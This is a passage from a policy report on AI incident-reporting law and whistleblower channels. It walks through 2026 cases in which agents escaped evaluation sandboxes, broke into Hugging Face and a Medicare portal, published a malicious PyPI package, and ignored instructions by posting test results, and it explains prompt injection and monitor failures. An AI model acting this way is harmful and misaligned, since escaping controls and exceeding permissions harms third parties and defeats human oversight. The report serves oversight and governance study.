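| Illinois, SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours | learns enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
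| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose that on 1 March an AI agent takes over a warehouse robot and injures a worker. By 4 March the lab has logs showing that its own agent was probably the cause, and on 20 March it finishes an investigation that confirms this. The report would be due by 7 March in New York and Illinois. California's law doesn't define "discovering", so the report there would be due on 19 March if good evidence is enough, or on 4 April if the lab must first confirm the cause. The later date is four weeks after the deadline in the other two states, and a slower investigation would push it back further.

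All three states also require a lab to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding that a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone. The rule matters most for labs that wouldn't call the police on their own. Read literally, though, it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, and stolen weights don't become one until somebody is hurt. A lab that learned on Monday that thieves planned to use its model in an attack on Wednesday might have no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

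The reports are short. In California, a report includes the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the lab was using the model internally. A lab may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists nearly the same contents and also makes amendments optional.

### Europe's deadlines by type of harm

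The EU asks for much more. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act doesn't say how many days that is. The Code of Practice does, for companies that sign it, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, gives the deadlines:

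- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A lab has twice as long to report a death as it does to report a cybersecurity breach, probably because authorities can still contain a cyberattack in its first few days, whereas it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death. A reasonable suspicion of such a link is enough to require a report.

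The European Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The first report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the lab's response and any action it recommends to authorities. The lab reports without waiting for missing information and notes what it doesn't yet know. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then it must also have added an analysis of the root cause, including any safeguards that failed, and any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses.

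California's form doesn't ask for the root cause, which is the part another lab could most easily learn from. However, labs report near misses only as background to an incident that caused harm, so a lab with a hundred near misses and no serious incident would have nothing to file under this procedure.

A company that builds on a lab's model may also have to report failures. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes separate rules for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank sold a product in that category under its own name, both the bank and the lab could have to report the same failure. Having both reports might be useful, since the bank would know what happened to the customer and the lab would know what happened inside the model.

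### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISSI. The practices define incidents far more broadly than the states do. As the National Law Review explains, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has placed on their task, or the measures that keep them under human oversight. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires injury or damage.

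The examples include unauthorised payments, machinery movements and contact with outsiders. Anthropic's 20 visa applications to the State Department would almost certainly qualify, although they clearly wouldn't be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

"Uninstructed" here excludes both actions that the operator asked for and actions that an attacker caused. Suppose a criminal hides text on a web page telling a bank's agent to email out customer records, a trick known as prompt injection. If the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the leak is an ordinary cybersecurity incident and not primarily a control incident. If the agent emails out the records because it concluded that this would finish its task faster, the leak is a control incident. The distinction is useful because the first failure calls for better defences against outsiders, and the second calls for changes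 to the model or its limits. But staff often can't tell the two apart in the first hours, so a lab that classifies an incident before reporting it could lose a good deal of time.

The practices follow an incident through five stages:

- Prepare: give agents only the access their tasks need, rehearse the response, and start a training run or evaluation only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- Detect: monitor the model, the software around it and the network, and plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an escaped agent touches them.
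- Respond: stop the affected agent, pause similar ones, and preserve the model's weights and logs, including actions that a control blocked.
- Recover: rebuild from clean copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it.
- Report: tell affected companies, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

Three of the ten practices belong to the reporting stage. A lab should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including companies the agents only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with the people cleaning up. It should first meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA, the lab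 should also publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

A lab can ignore these recommendations without breaking the law. But lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. This is plausible, because a company suing a lab over a break-in would want to ask why the lab hadn't done what three federal agencies recommended.

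California's SB 53 offers another possible route. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or even guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules. A lab that opts for the substitute violates state law if it doesn't comply with it. But the substitute has to be at least roughly as strict as SB 53 on incident reporting, and that standard would be hard to meet with a set of voluntary practices.

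The Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure is much stronger, but in December Emil Michael's process for it was still being designed. He still has to make the hardest decisions, such as what "immediately" means. It could mean an hour after the first alarm or an hour after a team confirms it, and a lab that reported every alarm would mostly be reporting false ones. Congress is considering a more definite but much narrower requirement. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

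### Four events under each set of rules

The table applies the rules to four events. It assumes that the company is a frontier developer that has signed the EU Code, and that the Code applies to the model. For New York and Illinois, it uses the rules as they will stand from January.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU | Federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes its sandbox, and staff stop it inside the lab | No, unless it deceived the lab in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | Probably not, unless it seriously breached the lab's own security | Yes, as a control incident; as a near miss if the sandbox held |
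| An agent breaks into another company and injures nobody | No, with the same exception, or if damage passes $1 billion | Yes if the breach is serious, within 5 days | Yes, and the lab should tell the victim |
| Someone steals a model's weights, and nobody is injured | No, unless a catastrophe follows | Yes, within 5 days | Not as a control incident, unless an agent took them uninstructed |
| An agent out of its developer's control injures someone | Yes: 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | Yes if the injury is serious (15 days) or fatal (10 days) | Yes, if the agent's actions were uninstructed |

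The states' rules apply mainly in the last row, after someone has been hurt. The federal practices cover the most events but are not binding. The Force's demand would presumably cover the break-in and the injury, but it is unclear whether it covers an escape that staff stopped.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said that the incident did not meet the mandatory reporting threshold, GovAI reports. The second row shows why. Nobody was injured, which rules out the parts on weights and loss of control, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves only the part on deception. An evaluation of hacking ability isn't obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, so the exception for evaluations might not have protected OpenAI. But someone would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, rather than only attacking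 a third party, and that this demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The officials probably read the law correctly. That is a good reason to change it, since a swarm of agents breaking into a major company is just the kind of warning that its drafters wanted the state to receive.

### Do the EU's duties cover a model under test?

The same row shows a duty to report in the EU, but a lab could contest it. An agent that breaks out during an evaluation may be running on an unreleased model, and Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. On a narrow reading, that exemption covers a failure in a pre-release evaluation, so the lab does not have to report it to the AI Office.

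Lawyers who favour a broad reading also have decent arguments. act legal takes the reporting obligations to apply across a model's entire lifecycle, "not only at deployment". Weights can be stolen before release as easily as afterwards, so a duty that began only at release would miss many of the incidents the Code's five-day deadline is meant to cover. Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. An agent running uncontrolled on another company's servers is certainly operating in the real world, though "testing in real-world conditions" describes a planned field trial better than an accident.

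The Commission answers this through the Code, which it accepts as an adequate way to show compliance. The Code, as reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), commits signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". This nearly settles the question for companies that have signed, but not for others, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act and only the courts can finally decide how far the exemption goes. GovAI says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. This suggests that OpenAI did not want to rely on the narrow reading, but it is weak evidence about what the law requires, because companies often notify regulators out of caution.

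### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, asks policymakers in the US states and the EU to make seven changes:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
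5. Specify which data labs must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.
7. Make labs plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and get the lessons to the rest of the industry.

The states and the EU would benefit most from different changes on this list. California's definition already applies to unreleased models, and its form includes a question about internal use, so covering training and evaluation more explicitly would change little there. California's problem is the injury requirement, which a near-miss rule would largely remove. The EU already counts a serious cyberattack without injuries, so its main problem is that it is unclear whether its rules cover models still being tested.

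Reporting rules everywhere depend on tracing and data preservation, because the time limit for reporting can't start until someone knows what happened. A company that finds an intruder in its logs may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. If the lab has deleted the agent's transcripts by then, investigators can't recover the agent's reasoning. The federal practices already recommend keeping this material, so lawmakers could make that recommendation compulsory.

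### Near misses, safe harbours and their costs

The main reason to report near misses is that they happen more often than disasters and have many of the same causes. A regulator that learns only from disasters learns slowly and after great harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents in its analysis. It lists several uses for incident reports, including finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate what to charge.

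Overload is a serious objection. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab runs a million agent tasks a day, and that in one of every 10,000 a control stops an agent from reaching a computer it shouldn't. That makes 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. A state office with five analysts, each reading two reports a day on 220 working days, can read 2,200 a year. It would leave 94% of the reports unread, probably including the one that mattered.

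A better threshold solves most of this. The lab could report a near miss individually only when a single remaining safeguard, or luck, prevented the harm, and send totals for everything else. If one near miss in 500 met that test, the office would receive 73 detailed reports a year from this lab, few enough to read properly. The totals would have some value too, because a sudden rise would justify a call to the lab. Labs would have to judge for themselves which safeguard was the last one, and some would judge in their own favor, but an auditor with access to the logs could check.

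Legal exposure is harder to deal with because a candid report is a written account of a company's own failure, and its lawyers will want it to be vague. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and rivals but not from prosecutors. In Illinois the report goes directly to the Attorney General. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal questions whether this will hold in practice.

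*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes it also describes something like a bond, which developers would pay at the start and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. A safe harbour has little downside if it only stops a regulator from using a lab's own prompt report as evidence against it. The downside is much larger if it also protects the lab from claims by a company its agents broke into, since the victim would then have to bear its own losses to encourage the lab to report. The narrow version seems clearly worth piloting. It should lapse if the lab reports late or leaves out something important, because otherwise a lab could get protection by filing a report that nobody can use.

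Even a good safe harbour won't help if a lab never looks for failures. New York's and Illinois's reporting deadlines run from when a lab learns certain facts, and a lab that doesn't search its transcripts learns fewer of them. Reporting rules therefore have to be accompanied by rules on monitoring and data preservation, or the most careful labs will file the most reports and appear to be the most dangerous.

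Reports may also leak. A detailed account of how an agent got past a monitor could help a criminal do the same, and attackers might target a state emergency office if it holds such accounts from every major lab. One response is to keep sensitive details out of the formal report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A lab could tell the state that a monitor failed and how badly, and give the technical explanation only to people who run similar monitors. But if the sharing is voluntary, the lab decides which failures to explain.

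The states have dealt with leaks by restricting what information is released. California requires Cal OES to limit access to reports on internal use, and to publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. These summaries are annual, beginning on 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by the start of 2029 in Illinois. An annual total would be of little help to a lab trying to fix a monitor. California's first summary may not even include a total, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 seem not to have met the definition.

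## How can employees and outsiders report what a lab does not?

California's annual summary can cover only failures the state knows about, and the state so far relies mainly on labs to report them. A lab may overlook a failure, as Anthropic did when its first search missed a set of transcripts. It may find one and decide, honestly or not, that it falls below the legal threshold. Or it may deliberately stay silent and hope no one finds out. A shorter reporting deadline does little to solve these problems.

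Outsiders find it especially hard to tell when a lab has switched off a safeguard. When a lab turns off the monitor on its agents, the number of flagged actions falls, so the lab looks safer on paper. There may be nothing to report until an agent does visible damage. The staff who run the monitor know the lab is not safer, and the people whose computers the agents reach eventually learn this too. Both groups now have official reporting channels, but those for staff are considerably better.

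### An engineer finds a monitor switched off

Suppose an engineer at a large lab notices in the logs that a training run has gone three weeks without its monitor. She believes a manager turned it off to save computing power. That motive is plausible, given how much computing power OpenAI's monitoring uses, but she could be wrong, because another team may have replaced the monitor with a newer one.

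In California, an employee's protection depends on what her lab has promised in public. If the lab's safety framework commits it to monitoring every training run that uses tools, switching the monitor off probably violates SB 53. California's general whistleblower law then protects her if she reports it to a government agency or a superior, because the law covers any employee with reasonable cause to believe that her employer broke a law. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, describes this as a real gain because staff can now safely tell the authorities that a lab's account of its framework is false.

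A vague framework also leaves staff with less that they can safely report. If the framework promises only "appropriate oversight", an employee may need the separate protection that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives to warnings about dangers that break no law. This protection covers only "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and the threshold for catastrophic risk is as high as it is for incident reports.

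It is unclear whether the engineer is a covered employee. LawAI thinks that most people whose work relates to AI safety probably are, but that a court could limit the term to the safety team. The law defines a critical safety incident inconsistently, in a way that favours the broad reading. For company reports, the theft of model weights counts only if somebody dies or is injured, but in the whistleblower provisions a loss of property is enough. Staff who protect the weights from theft are therefore arguably managing the risk of such an incident.

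The table compares her position with that of an engineer under an EU contract. National laws based on the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive apply to the engineer, and the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for potential whistleblowers.

| What happens | California contract | EU contract |
|---|---|---|
| She reports inside the lab | The law protects her if she reasonably believes that the lab broke a law. Covered employees can also warn of a catastrophic danger. | The law protects her if she reasonably believes that the lab breached the AI Act. |
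| She reports to an authority | Same protection. She can tell any government agency about a breach of the law, but SB 53 protects a warning of catastrophic danger only if it goes to the Attorney General or a federal authority. | Same protection. She doesn't have to report inside the lab first. |
| She goes to the press | No explicit protection. | Protection only in some cases, such as imminent danger to the public or an earlier report that got no proper response within three months. |
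| The lab fires her | If she shows that her report contributed, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. | The lab must prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with her report. |

Large developers in California must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The lab must update the reporter every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director a report accuses. If the manager acted alone, this could work well, because the board would learn of the missing monitor within about three months.

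SB 53 doesn't forbid a lab to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and only a handful of people may have read the logs of the training run it describes. LawAI also points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the reporting channel, but reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. An engineer acting on a hunch could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the lab punished her.

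In the EU, she could go to the AI Office without giving her name. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an online channel for people with a professional connection to a model provider, with a secure inbox where they can answer follow-up questions anonymously. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the case falls under its powers. The office should then tell her what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

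AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three staff members receive all reports sent through the channel and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. AIWI, which supports AI insiders who have concerns, advised on the channel's policies but acknowledges that it can't verify how they work in practice.

Her main legal difficulty in the EU is that the monitor was used on a training run, not a product. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from internal deployment. They also expected reporting to a national authority to give the strongest protection, though they wrote before the AI Office opened its tool. She may have to choose between the office that best understands monitors and the one that gives her the most legal protection.

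An engineer in San Francisco can also use the AI Office's tool, although EU law won't protect her from retaliation. The tool could still be a good option if she doubts that she is a covered employee, because she would then have to rely on anonymity for protection.

### Contractors and the odds that anyone reports

California offers much less protection if a contractor finds the missing monitor. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to the analysis for the California Assembly. Yet labs often hire contractors to attack their models and run safety evaluations. A contractor hired to get past the monitor may have less protection than an employee who doesn't work on safety and only hears that the monitor is missing. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors, and it protects warnings of a serious danger even if nobody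 has broken a law.

Suppose that 20 people know the monitor is off, and that each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 1%, the result falls to 18%. Leaving the fear as it was but silencing 16 of the 20, because they have no protection, has almost the same effect:

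1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

So the number of people the law protects matters about as much as how well it protects them. Even with good protection, the real chance that someone speaks up is probably lower than 64%, because colleagues don't decide independently. They share a manager and an employment contract, and each may assume that somebody else has already spoken up.

LawAI accepts that staff who manage these risks are likely to make better-informed reports, which is a reason to cover only them. A lab might also reasonably worry that a wider group would leak trade secrets or raise false alarms, but a law can address this by restricting who receives the reports. A mistaken report to the Attorney General takes up some of an investigator's time, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

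California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer only up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A lawsuit is the greater threat to a lab. SB 53 lets a covered employee who wins recover attorney's fees, and it lets a judge issue a temporary order against the lab during the case. The judge must consider whether the lab's conduct would deter other staff from speaking up.

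### What earlier disclosures changed

In the best-known case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

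Lawmakers learned from these disclosures how labs could keep their staff quiet, but the disclosures are much weaker evidence that a whistleblower can tell an authority about a particular failed safeguard. Senator Chuck Grassley, who has since written a federal whistleblower bill, argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage disclosures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects. But that might not have helped Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public, because SB 53 protects disclosures to authorities and certain people inside the lab. Its definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former staff either.

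In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage other staff from speaking up because almost nobody can prove retaliation. The burden-of-proof rule in California's SB 53 is meant to help, but it applies only to disclosures that the law protects. A serious concern about children using a chatbot may not qualify, because it may involve neither a breach of the law nor a catastrophic risk.

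### Proposals in Congress

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. That phrase comes from older federal law, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The engineer could therefore report the missing monitor without working out whether it might cost a billion dollars, but she would still have to explain what specific danger it created.

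Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Sayidali and colleagues considered this amendment the best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. Bills that have not become law when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. But Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties, so a new version seems likely.

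Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a House bill in October that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. That jurisdiction probably covers most US labs.

Federal law could also weaken the whistleblower protections staff already have. A House package that began as the Great American AI Act includes its own protections, but it has been split into separate bills. The package is partly meant to bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If Congress displaced SB 53 without passing the new protections, staff in California could lose their right to warn of catastrophic dangers when no law has been broken.

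### Reports from outside the lab

Outsiders sometimes find what a lab has not disclosed, as when researchers found OpenAI agents on a German wiki. In California, anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the report must explain why the event qualifies, which an outsider can seldom do. For example, a company that finds an AI agent on its servers can describe the intrusion, but usually can't tell whether the agent deceived its developer.

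SB 53 also gives public reports a lower priority. Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. Its annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it leaves out unreviewed public reports.

The EU has two channels for outsiders, and neither is anonymous. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems from the company that made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. A user of a lab's own chatbot can therefore complain about it. But the tool excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out labs' duties for the models themselves, so the user can't complain through it that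 the lab failed to assess the model's risks or report a serious incident.

Under Article 89(2), only downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on another company's model, can file formal complaints about those duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to explain why they qualify and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A bank that has built a customer-service agent on a lab's model would qualify. The bank's own correspondence might be enough to show that the lab had withheld technical information it owed the bank, but the bank would probably never find out if the lab had switched off a monitor during training.

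The bank may also hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on. The Commission treats complaints confidentially, but a lab could often guess which customer had sent one. A company that the lab's agents had broken into might be more willing to complain, but it could file a formal complaint only if it also built an AI system on a general-purpose model. Otherwise, it could still write to the AI Office, but without the standing of a formal complainant.

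As of December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have published figures on how many people use these channels. From 1 January 2027, the California Attorney General must report each year on disclosures from covered employees, but the figures will include only disclosures the office has reviewed. LawAI argues that the Attorney General and Cal OES both need specialised expertise to judge what they receive. To act on the engineer's report, someone at either office would have to read the lab's logs and tell whether the monitor was missing or another team had replaced it.

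## How did authorities learn of the 2026 agent incidents?

Governments usually learned of the best-documented agent incidents of 2026 from the labs, in one case almost three months after the event. One victim noticed an intruder in its own systems, four outside researchers pieced together agents' messages on a public website, and the labs found most of the other incidents by searching records of old runs. No whistleblower seems to have revealed any of these incidents.

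The public learns of an incident after three delays. The lab takes time to detect what its agent did, then to tell the affected organisation or an authority, and then somebody has to publish it. Legal deadlines mostly shorten the second delay, but in 2026 detection usually took the longest.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out an intrusion the company detected earlier that week. Hugging Face did not say whose agents they were, and OpenAI, which was running them, did not know that its agents were responsible.

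OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, gives OpenAI's timeline. On 8 July, agents being tested for hacking ability got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

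Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems, but nothing at first connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible for the break-in, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

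European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express. The officials gave no dates, but OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission probably had no more than a day's notice of OpenAI's incident.

That is fast, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in:

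- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were again using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and reported the flaw to its maker the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

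OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or see why it mattered. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

The date OpenAI discovered the problem depends on which problem is meant. It discovered the break-in on 20 July, but it had evidence that agents were getting around its controls on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in began. If near misses had been reportable within 72 hours, a report on the June alert would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But a state office probably would not have acted on it, since OpenAI's own staff had looked at the same facts and let the test continue.

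OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The June alert also reached staff in time, so an earlier warning would have helped only if staff had treated it differently from the June one.

The one-day gap between the discovery and the announcement was not typical of OpenAI. On 20 July it disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private and had posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that this disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event, and two months after OpenAI had celebrated the same model's mathematical work. OpenAI probably had much less reason to wait in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public.

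### Anthropic searches its old runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 past evaluation runs. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

The test environments had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied them. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

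Its account is slightly inconsistent about which organisations had heard by then. In one passage Anthropic notified all three on the Monday, in the next it was still trying to reach the third, and in the closing section it was reaching out to all three. Most likely it tried all three and reached two. Neither of those two had noticed anything.

In one incident, an Anthropic model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. The removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which learned what its model had done only from its own transcripts.

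Once somebody searched, it took only two days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed since April, for at least 85 days. That search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported in September.

The news that agents had escaped from a test was the useful part of OpenAI's July announcement for other labs. Anthropic started searching two days after hearing it and didn't need the technical details, which OpenAI published five weeks later. A short early notice can therefore be very useful to a rival, even if it leaves out most of what it would like to know.

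Anthropic encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) briefly mentions that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems. It gives no dates for either company, so Google's Gemini incident can't be compared with the others on how quickly it was disclosed.

### How Australia found out about Medicare

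OpenAI also searched its old runs and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. The fullest account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline.

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. Between around 4 and 5am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively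 minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September. The email was sent to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says the email was five paragraphs long and signed "Best".

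The government then added delays of its own:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
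| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Albanese was angry, with good reason, that his government had heard nothing until 10 September. OpenAI had known for at least 29 days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Marles earlier that month, and Marles said that Altman did not mention it. But the email offered a briefing, and the government took 12 days to reply with questions. If the agent had left something harmful on the server, each day of the government's delay would have mattered as much as each day of OpenAI's.

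The total delay was 83 days in both US and Australian time. The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, which was 19 June in Australia, and the Australian date of the email was 10 September. News reports usually give the delay as 84 days because they count from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

A more important disagreement is over how many government sites were involved. Albanese named three other bodies whose websites the agent may have interacted with, and Marles said those interactions looked "entirely normal". But the released documents describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Both accounts could be true, since an agent that fails to get in sees only public pages, but "entirely normal" understates the attempt. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI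 Inquiry* (2026) adds that OpenAI later notified Australia of a sixth site.

### Should a lab finish investigating before it reports?

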